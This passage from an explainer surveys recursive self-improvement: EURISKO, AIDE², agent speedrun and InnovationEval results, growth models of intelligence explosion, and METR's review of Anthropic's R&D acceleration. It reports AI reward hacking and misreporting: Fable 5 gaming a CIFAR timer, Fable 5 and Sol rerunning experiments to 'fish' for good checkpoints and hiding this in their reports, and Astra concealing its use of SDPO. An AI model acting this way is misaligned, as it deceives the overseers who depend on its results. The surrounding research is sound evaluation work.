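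Weco described AIDE² as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement, at what it called Level 1. It is evidence that an AI can improve an AI research agent faster than a small team of experts. The stronger claim of recursive self-improvement would need a further experiment, in which the seventh version replaced the outer agent and found the next improvements sooner than the original outer agent could, given the same starting point and budget.

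### How general the methods were, and how far the gains fed back

| System | What it found | Where the result applies | What stayed fixed | Effect on later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Fleets and rules for designing them | One game, with a few wider rules | Part of the scoring code | Helped at first, then stalled |
| Architecture search | Network designs | Mostly images | Building blocks, training method | None beyond each search |
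| VeLO | An optimiser | Many small networks | The way of training it | None |
| DiscoRL | A reinforcement-learning rule | Many games | The form of the rule, the search method | Better evidence within the search |
| AlphaTensor | Ways to multiply tables | One calculation | The game, the learning method | Better play within the search |
| AlphaEvolve | Many separate programs | One task each | The tests, and the model during a search | Slightly faster training of later models |
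| STOP | Improvers of code | Several kinds of puzzle | The model, the tests | Up with GPT-4, down with GPT-3.5 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding scaffold | Programming, with several models | The model, the tests, the choice of parents | Moderate help |
| AIDE² | A research scaffold | Machine-learning tasks | The hidden test | Not established |

None of these systems found a single algorithm that could replace specialised methods. The most general discoveries, VeLO and DiscoRL, are learning methods, and neither helps much in finding a better learning method. Programming scaffolds are less general, but these agents change themselves by programming, so a better scaffold helps them make the next improvement. This is a small-scale example of what Chalmers calls a self-amplifying capacity, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's extra 11 points are a rough measure of its strength.

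EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic shows why the people who build such systems don't let the program change its own scoring test. A program that can change its test can get a perfect score without improving at anything. The need for a trustworthy test also limits what these programs can work on. Der Spiegel (2026) reports a researcher's view that people still have to decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that an AI which cannot tell whether its own result is good may stop after one round. A fixed test also stops providing guidance once the score nears the maximum, and then somebody has to write a harder one.

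The language model is the more important constraint. A scaffold can only draw out what the model is able to do, so there is a limit to how much a better scaffold can help. Replacing the model raises that limit, but until recently no system in the table could do this itself, apart from AlphaEvolve's small contribution to training Gemini. SIA and TTT-Discover have begun to change models within the loop, but both start with models that people had already given general abilities through long and expensive training.

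Recursive, a start-up that signed a $410 million computing agreement in July 2026, says in an announcement from Amazon (2026) that its research system already outperforms years of human optimisation and that this advantage "will compound". The first claim is believable given the results from AlphaEvolve and AIDE². If the advantage did compound, each improvement in a series would take less computing or less time to find than the one before. The systems in the table have not produced such a series on a problem where people had already done well.

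Unlike EURISKO, which stopped improving, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine have both progressed at roughly a human pace. Yudkowsky had thought this extremely unlikely for a self-improving process, according to the summary of his argument in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*. He could fairly reply that neither system was fully self-improving, because most of the reasoning came from the language model, which the loop either left unchanged or took months to change.

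## Tests of AI agents as AI researchers

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds still rely on a language model that people trained. To replace those people, a model would have to do the research needed to build its own successor. In 2026, several groups tested how close current models are to doing this.

The tests are relevant to the premise that general advances are rare. If a general model can make such advances, running thousands of copies of it could make them much more common. If it can only tune and combine known methods, it could still speed up AI research for a while, because many past gains came from small adjustments. But useful combinations would become harder to find unless people kept adding new ideas.

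### Speedruns

In a speedrun, competitors try to train a network to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The nanoGPT speedrun uses a small language model with 124 million adjustable values. One version counts the training steps needed to reduce the model's error to a target. Competitors may change the optimiser, its settings and the network's starting values, but little else.

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 models on this task. Each agent had eight processors and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps and were told only that a better one existed. The human record was 2,600 steps. To claim a new best, an agent had to train the network eight times from random seeds it could not change, and the average error had to be below the target by a margin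 that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Length of run | Gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
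| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes included limiting the size of each update, averaging the network's values near the end of training, and keeping the learning rate (how far each step moves those values) high for longer. All of them resembled published techniques.

Almost every model found the same good ideas, but the weaker ones often discarded them. Some dropped an idea after a single bad run, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change because of bugs in its own code. The stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried combining pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped together. One of its late retests saved 31 steps. The best models were therefore good at telling real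 gains from noise, which is much of what makes meta-optimisation difficult.

The exact ranking is less certain. After 24 hours, Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps, while two runs by the same model typically differed by about 54. Fable 5's much larger final lead came partly from running three times as long. Time wasn't the only factor, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran for six days and gained far less.

Other nanoGPT tests have been less favourable to the agents. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by Prime Intellect, describes two agents that made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in the spring. One of them reached 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990, but by August the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect also cites a test by the company Intology, in which agents recovered less than a tenth of the progress humans had made in five months.

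The evaluation group METR (2026) estimated that people working on the nanoGPT speedrun spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each further 1 per cent improvement. In preliminary runs, agents were better value than people only on budgets of up to $3,000 at most, and perhaps not on any budget. Agents can make the first improvements cheaply and still be a poor replacement for a researcher working for months.

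Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program runs a similar loop on the training code of a small model. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes Karpathy as saying that the results were "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)", although the adjustments were real. They included new optimiser settings and, in some cases, a different random seed, which can improve one result by luck without improving the method.

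Fable 5 came closer to a new idea in a speedrun on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The aim is to train a network to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible on a single processor, and the record was 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. Fable 5 shrank the photographs from 32 pixels across to 24 for the first part of training, then used 28, and finished at full size. The network needed slightly more training because smaller pictures contain less information, but each early step took much less computation. The best version took 1.83 seconds, 7.6 per cent less than the record.

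Competitors in ImageNet speedruns have long used this technique, but no public CIFAR entry had used it. Fable 5 carried it over from ImageNet. Many human advances begin in the same way, as when researchers applied the transformer, first used for translation, to images. Opus 4.8 had also listed the technique as an idea, but it wrongly identified the technique as already used in an existing entry and never tried it.

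Fable 5 also looked for ways to get better times without making its program faster. The timer showed a gain of 22 per cent during the runs, and much of the gap between that figure and the real gain came from these tricks. Fable 5 moved preparation outside the timed period, paused for a minute to let the processor cool, and resubmitted the same program in the hope of getting a faster machine. People had to read the code to find out how much of the gain was real.

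### Inventing a training method

In a speedrun, any change that lowers the score counts as progress. Epoch AI designed InnovationEval, by contrast, to test whether a model can invent a new learning method as good as one that people had recently published. Owen and Bye summarised the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* in October 2026.

The human method was self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a technique for post-training, which is the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gets a score for each attempt. With SDPO, it gets feedback on the attempt, such as an error message, and uses it to re-evaluate each step. Training then moves the model towards these new evaluations, so that it can do better next time without the feedback.

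Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours each, but no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. Each had to come up with an idea, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Comparing the methods after similar amounts of time, and leaving out gains from repeated runs, reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even this small improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

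Both models wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, they repeated almost identical training runs to take advantage of random variation. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports described the supposedly new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Anyone using such an agent would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agent saves.

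Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored higher, but their results are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. The companies released both models while Epoch AI was still finishing its report. Astra got the best score with a partial copy of SDPO. It never named the method in its own report, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. These results are weak evidence about whether the models can invent methods, but they do show that the models had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they knew it. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5 also failed to match SDPO when given the text of the paper.

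SDPO is a hard standard to meet, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked and most new training ideas fail. A typical human researcher with the same budget would probably not have invented anything as good. Human research succeeds partly because thousands of people try different things, and nobody has yet published a test in which thousands of agents try to invent a method like SDPO. A low score from a few agents is therefore stronger evidence about what one agent can do than about what a large number of them could find.

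### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) removed the score. It took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how a language model's different personas are organised and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions are no longer reliable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for the language model, additional money for processors, and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

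The agents read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable writing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Both papers clearly failed as research, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the original authors had tried first, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, concluded that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work, and spent the remaining days writing that up.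 Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded the papers, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring problems. The agents were poor at judging what makes a result worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to criticism and rarely started over. They also misjudged their resources, leaving more than half of the language-model budget unspent, and gradually lost track of their instructions; both papers exceeded the conference's length limit.

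AI reviewers gave the agents many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a score to train models to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't distinguish a good reviewer from one that rejects everything.

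A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It reported its negative result honestly, but it had exaggerated its results in InnovationEval, where it had a number to beat. One run of each kind is not enough to be sure, but a visible score may encourage models to exaggerate as well as to make progress.

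The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. These biases might matter for a borderline paper, but the reviews describe basic faults in the data and reasoning. The sample is a more serious weakness, because two questions cannot represent all of AI research and nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is this open-ended.

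### One model training another

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it announced that Sol, the largest model in the family, had post-trained a smaller one called Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short prompt asking it to find the right training settings, choose processors, start the job and check that it was running correctly. An OpenAI researcher said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

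Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the settings already existed because OpenAI had used them to post-train Sol. Sol adapted them to a smaller model and ran the job. Liu estimated that this saved two researchers about two weeks. That is useful, but the work involved little discovery. Sol also trained a cheaper, weaker model than itself, whereas recursive self-improvement requires training a better one.

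OpenAI's formal assessment was more cautious. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts every model in the family below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR tested Sol separately and, according to R&D World, concluded that it does not make fully automated AI research possible. METR's evaluation was not entirely independent, because OpenAI had to approve the text (METR, 2026).

### Tuning and invention

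| Test | What decided success | Best result | Source of the winning changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Number of training steps | 82% of the gap to the human record | Known techniques, tuned and combined |
| CIFAR speedrun | Training time | Record time cut by 7.6% | A technique from another speedrun |
| InnovationEval | Gain compared with SDPO | 15%, among models that had not seen SDPO | Apparently earlier methods |
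| Unpublished questions | Judgement of the original authors | 2 out of 6 | Mostly earlier work |
| Post-training of Luna | A working training run | About two weeks saved for two people | Settings made for Sol |

The agents did best where every small improvement counted. An agent can win a speedrun by adding up many modest gains from known techniques, but it could match SDPO only by finding something that the existing method lacked. A clear score was not enough, because InnovationEval had one too. A lack of computing power does not explain the difference either, since Fable 5's best speedrun used at most about 1,700 GPU-hours, little more than half of its allowance in InnovationEval.

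Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger comparison, *Beyond Final Scores*. They gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 tasks, such as developing models and speeding up code for graphics chips. AI judges counted only 3 of the 252 best solutions as new methods. The rest mainly adapted or combined established ones. Li and colleagues also tested whether experience from earlier tasks helps with later ones, which a self-improving system would need. This experience raised one model's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered another's by 0.017.

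Agents that tune known methods can still outperform human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Opus 4.8 look for training methods that make a model less prone to ten faults, such as deceiving or flattering its users. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models more than four times as large. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start made no difference. Eight hours is a short time for research, and public tests already existed for all ten faults. But the result shows that a method an agent develops on one small model can carry over to larger ones.

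Current models can have new ideas, since Claude found the core of the new method for SAT. But a new learning method, unlike a correct proof, often performs badly until somebody adjusts the rest of the system to suit it, so an agent that drops ideas after one poor result will drop most of the original ones. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of novelty was a real limit of the models or a result of the speedrun, which rewards safe improvements. Both seem likely to have contributed.

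Agents are also weak at choosing research questions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picked its own topics and produced five papers, from first question to final revision, without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as good enough or nearly good enough for a conference workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low ratings for novelty and generality. The one or two sentences in the instructions that set the general area strongly affected the kind of research the agent produced.

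All these results come from small numbers of runs, and some may understate what the models can do. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. This could partly explain its poor result in InnovationEval, although it won the nanoGPT test by a wide margin.

The scores are also going out of date quickly. On the nanoGPT test, GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of the gap and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, closed 36 per cent. Both trail OpenAI's latest models. Latent Space reports that when GPT-6 Astra came out, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it the automated research intern he had wanted. But an intern usually works on somebody else's question, and newer models still showed little originality in Epoch AI's November test. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in another November test, five models fell short of the target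 on 25 machine-learning problems for which they had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

Progress in invention will be harder to track than progress in speedruns. A speedrun can use the same task for years, as long as the agents have not memorised the winning entries. A test like InnovationEval needs a good human discovery that is not in the models' training data, and the SDPO paper had probably entered the training data of two leading models before Epoch AI published its results.

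## When partial gains add up to self-sustaining acceleration

Agents that tune training runs well but seldom invent new methods can still speed up AI research, and each better model may speed it up a little more. Whether these partial gains become self-sustaining depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. That amount could be large for a collection of specialised tools and small for a single general learner, so knowing which of the two AI resembles is not enough to predict how fast it will improve. Economists have studied whether gains compound in this way for other technologies.

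### When the researchers are programs

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves a technology. Applied to AI, it is:

improvement per year = *c* × *L*ᵖ × *A*¹⁻ᵇ

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent *p* is usually below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *b* is above zero, the same researchers achieve smaller percentage gains as efficiency rises.

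Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant. Once efficiency has quadrupled, the researchers add twice as much efficiency per year as at the start. But the level they are adding to is four times as high, so percentage growth has halved. A company can make up for this only by hiring more researchers.

When AI systems do the research, better methods also increase the supply of labour. On a fixed stock of processors, doubling the systems' efficiency lets the company run twice as many of them. *L* therefore rises in step with *A*, and the yearly improvement becomes proportional to *A*¹⁺ᵖ⁻ᵇ. Percentage growth speeds up if *p* is larger than *b* and slows down if it is smaller. With *b* still at 0.5 and *p* at 0.8, a quadrupling of efficiency makes percentage growth about 1.5 times as fast. With *p* at 0.3, it falls to about three-quarters of its earlier rate. Good ideas run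 out equally quickly in both cases, so diminishing returns alone do not determine whether percentage growth slows.

The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this calculation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He adds that the AI systems could also work on making themselves cleverer, so the result is something of a lower bound.

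### The condition for acceleration

People still do much of the work in AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that also covers partial automation. It relies on elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1 per cent rise in an input raises the output by 0.5 per cent. Existing efficiency affects the flow of new improvements in two ways:

- It changes how hard the next improvement is to find. In Jones's equation, this elasticity is 1 − *b*.
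- It makes models more capable, and more capable models help to find improvements. The strength of this loop is the elasticity of capability to efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of new improvements to capability.

Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if the two effects add up to more than one. If they add up to less than one, the flow of improvements grows more slowly than efficiency, so efficiency's percentage growth rate falls.

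Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency directly raises the flow of improvements by 0.5 per cent. It also raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.2 per cent to the flow. The total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2, or 0.9, which is below one, so growth slows. If models become useful enough for each 1 per cent of capability to add 0.3 per cent instead, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. This could happen while people still do part of the research. Full automation does not guarantee a total above one, which is why Good's argument needed its missing step.

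Crossing the threshold may also be hard to notice. After efficiency has risen a thousandfold, the growth rate will have halved if the total stays at 0.9 and doubled if it stays at 1.1. Companies just below and just above the threshold would look much alike for years, and neither would appear to be undergoing FOOM.

### Specialised methods as bottlenecks

The total need not stay constant, and the claim that AI is a collection of specialised methods gives one reason why it might fall. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs computing both to generate attempts at a task and to update the model, and the two costs add up. If *A*₁ is the efficiency of updating and *A*₂ the efficiency of generating, overall efficiency *A* follows from:

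1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose both start at 1, and AI can improve only the generating step.

| Efficiency of generating (*A*₂) | Overall efficiency (*A*) | Gain since the start | Generating's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33-fold | 33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82-fold | 9% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98-fold | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2-fold | 0% |

Unlimited progress on one step only doubles overall efficiency. The last column also gives the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to *A*₂. A 1 per cent improvement in generating raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent at the start, but by only 0.01 per cent once generating is a hundred times as efficient. An AI could therefore keep getting better at its part of the work while each further improvement adds less and less to overall efficiency.

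Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. If code like this made up half the cost of a project, the 3-fold speedup would make the whole project 1.5 times as efficient, and the 52-fold speedup 1.96 times.

Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts. Progress speeds up while AI works through the parts it is good at, then slows until it learns to improve the others. Low limits on improvement, such as a chip's maximum speed, have a similar effect. Spurts will probably be largest in work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster.

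The size of a spurt depends on how much of the work AI can improve. If ten processes each make up a tenth of the work and AI can improve nine of them without limit, the total gain is at most tenfold, which is enough for a dramatic year or two. The specialist claim supports a limit on self-improvement only if AI can't improve some necessary part of the work, and that limit is low only if the part is already a large share of the total. A long list of separate methods doesn't limit a general model that can improve all of them.

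A spurt, or even a lasting acceleration, may also be confined to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability that helps to find better algorithms from the broad capability that makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capability has to improve for the loop to continue. AI research, mathematics and programming could speed up enormously while AI remained mediocre at management or biology for lack of data in those fields. But the narrow system might discover how to learn from much less data, and then its broad abilities would catch up.

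### How fast returns diminish

Thorstad's case against an explosion relies heavily on evidence that other kinds of research have needed more and more people to keep up the same pace. The best-known figures come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

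These figures are less discouraging than they seem. Fully automated research accelerates if the return to research, meaning the number of times a technology doubles each time research effort doubles, is above one. In Jones's equation, this return is *p* divided by *b*. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, a return of roughly five. Chips became much harder to improve, but progress would still have accelerated if each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers. For the American economy as a whole, the same economists' estimates imply a return of only about a third. Thorstad's evidence is therefore much stronger if AI research resembles the whole economy than if it resembles chip design.

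Estimates of the return for AI itself are mostly above one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put the return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the return stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

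Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the same question in a 2025 report on software research. Cunningham and colleagues cite the report among studies estimating that progress in algorithms would not sustain its own acceleration with a fixed number of human researchers. Eth and Davidson argued that automating the researchers' work could provide the feedback needed to sustain it.

All these estimates come from limited data and describe a past when many easy improvements remained. Thorstad's argument requires only that returns fall below one before progress has gone very far, even if they are above one today. Historical averages cannot rule out such a fall.

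### Experimental compute

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI this takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest was experimental compute, which any extra AI researchers would have to share.

How serious this obstacle is depends on whether labour can replace computing, for example by choosing better experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from how AI companies responded when the price of computing changed relative to wages. Their result depends on what counts as an experiment. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments remain informative, the obstacle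 is much weaker.

Small experiments would have understated the transformer's value, but researchers already make some successful predictions from very small runs, and automated researchers might improve the methods for doing so. Whitfill and Wu therefore identify the right question, but their result does not settle it.

Computing can limit progress in another way, because some methods are useful only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute grows too. They suggest that the real limit may be looser, because researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing.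 If it stopped growing, researchers would look for other kinds of methods.

Companies can also spend the revenue from better models on more processors, which lead to even better models. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if algorithms alone could not, but it depends on factories, power stations and local politics. American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

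### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of how close AI research is to the threshold. They multiply three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one:

1. The return to research, which they take to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
2. The response of capability to efficiency. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, doubling a model's effective compute has added about 4.5 points.
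3. The response of research effort to capability, which nobody has measured well.

With a return of 1, research effort has to double for efficiency to double again. An increase of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

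The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers estimated in a 2026 survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, whereas 15 per cent per point would have produced a gain of more than ninefold.

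The figure of 9 per cent is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is very unlikely that AI helped Anthropic's staff as much as working four times as fast would have. If the gain was twofold, the figure falls to about 4 per cent per point. Engineers' time is also only one part of research effort.

The threshold might also be too high. With a return to research of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, it falls from 15 per cent to about 8. If the whole training process has become ten times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI guesses, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent. But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a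 hundredfold in six months. The calculation is useful for showing what companies would need to measure, but the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

### The length of a round

In Jones's equation, each improvement immediately helps with the next one. If the total elasticity stays above one, the equation therefore predicts infinite efficiency by a definite date. Nobody expects that to happen, but the equation shows what conditions would be needed for progress to come anywhere near it.

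Ord replaces the smooth curve with separate rounds that each take some time. He proves that capability can pass every limit before a fixed date only if the gains add up without limit and the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time. If the rounds take a year, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a constant gain from each is enough. But if every round takes at least a day, only a limited number can finish before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each round adds.

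The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an example in 1985. Suppose computers do the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the researchers think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that building a new machine always takes at least a month. Speed follows Solomonoff's schedule for nearly four years, then doubles every month. Computers become about 4,000 times as fast every year from then on, without reaching a singularity.

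A minimum length for each round therefore rules out infinite growth but still permits FOOM. Ord thinks that when rounds cannot shrink to nothing, growth will normally be faster than exponential but never reach infinity. For AI, the practical issue is how long that minimum is. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, though nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

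### What AI companies report

AI already does much of the day-to-day work in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with its staff's, Claude's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models.

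Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code per person as before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated the effect on research by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helped with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, research output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

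The eightfold figure also gives some evidence about bottlenecks. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, then even if writing code took no time, researchers could only double their other work by moving their coding hours to it, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so coding can replace some other kinds of research work, for example when researchers run a quick test instead of thinking a question through.

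That inference fails if much of the extra code is padding. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa also describes elaborate tools that his colleagues would not have bothered to write by hand. After weighing these problems, he guesses that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

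### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The loop depends on whether writing more code makes models improve faster, which counts of code don't measure. METR examined this directly between August and October 2026, when it had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

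When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Progress on benchmarks had accelerated once before without much help from AI researchers. Epoch AI found that acceleration on three of four measures, and it seemed to come from models trained to reason at length.

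Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for the reply to Good, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

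Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold if automated research is a plausible cause. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure was above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

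### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Capability comes from algorithms and training compute together. For capability to improve twice as fast without faster growth in compute, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast.
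2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the speed-up would have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from their internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. Earlier estimates were much lower, but they show a similar gap between the researchers' speed-up and the overall result.

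| Estimate | Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of research or AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | 1.6 (engineering only) | 1.15–1.2 |
| Kwa, before allowing for padded code | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Cotra | About 10 | 2 |

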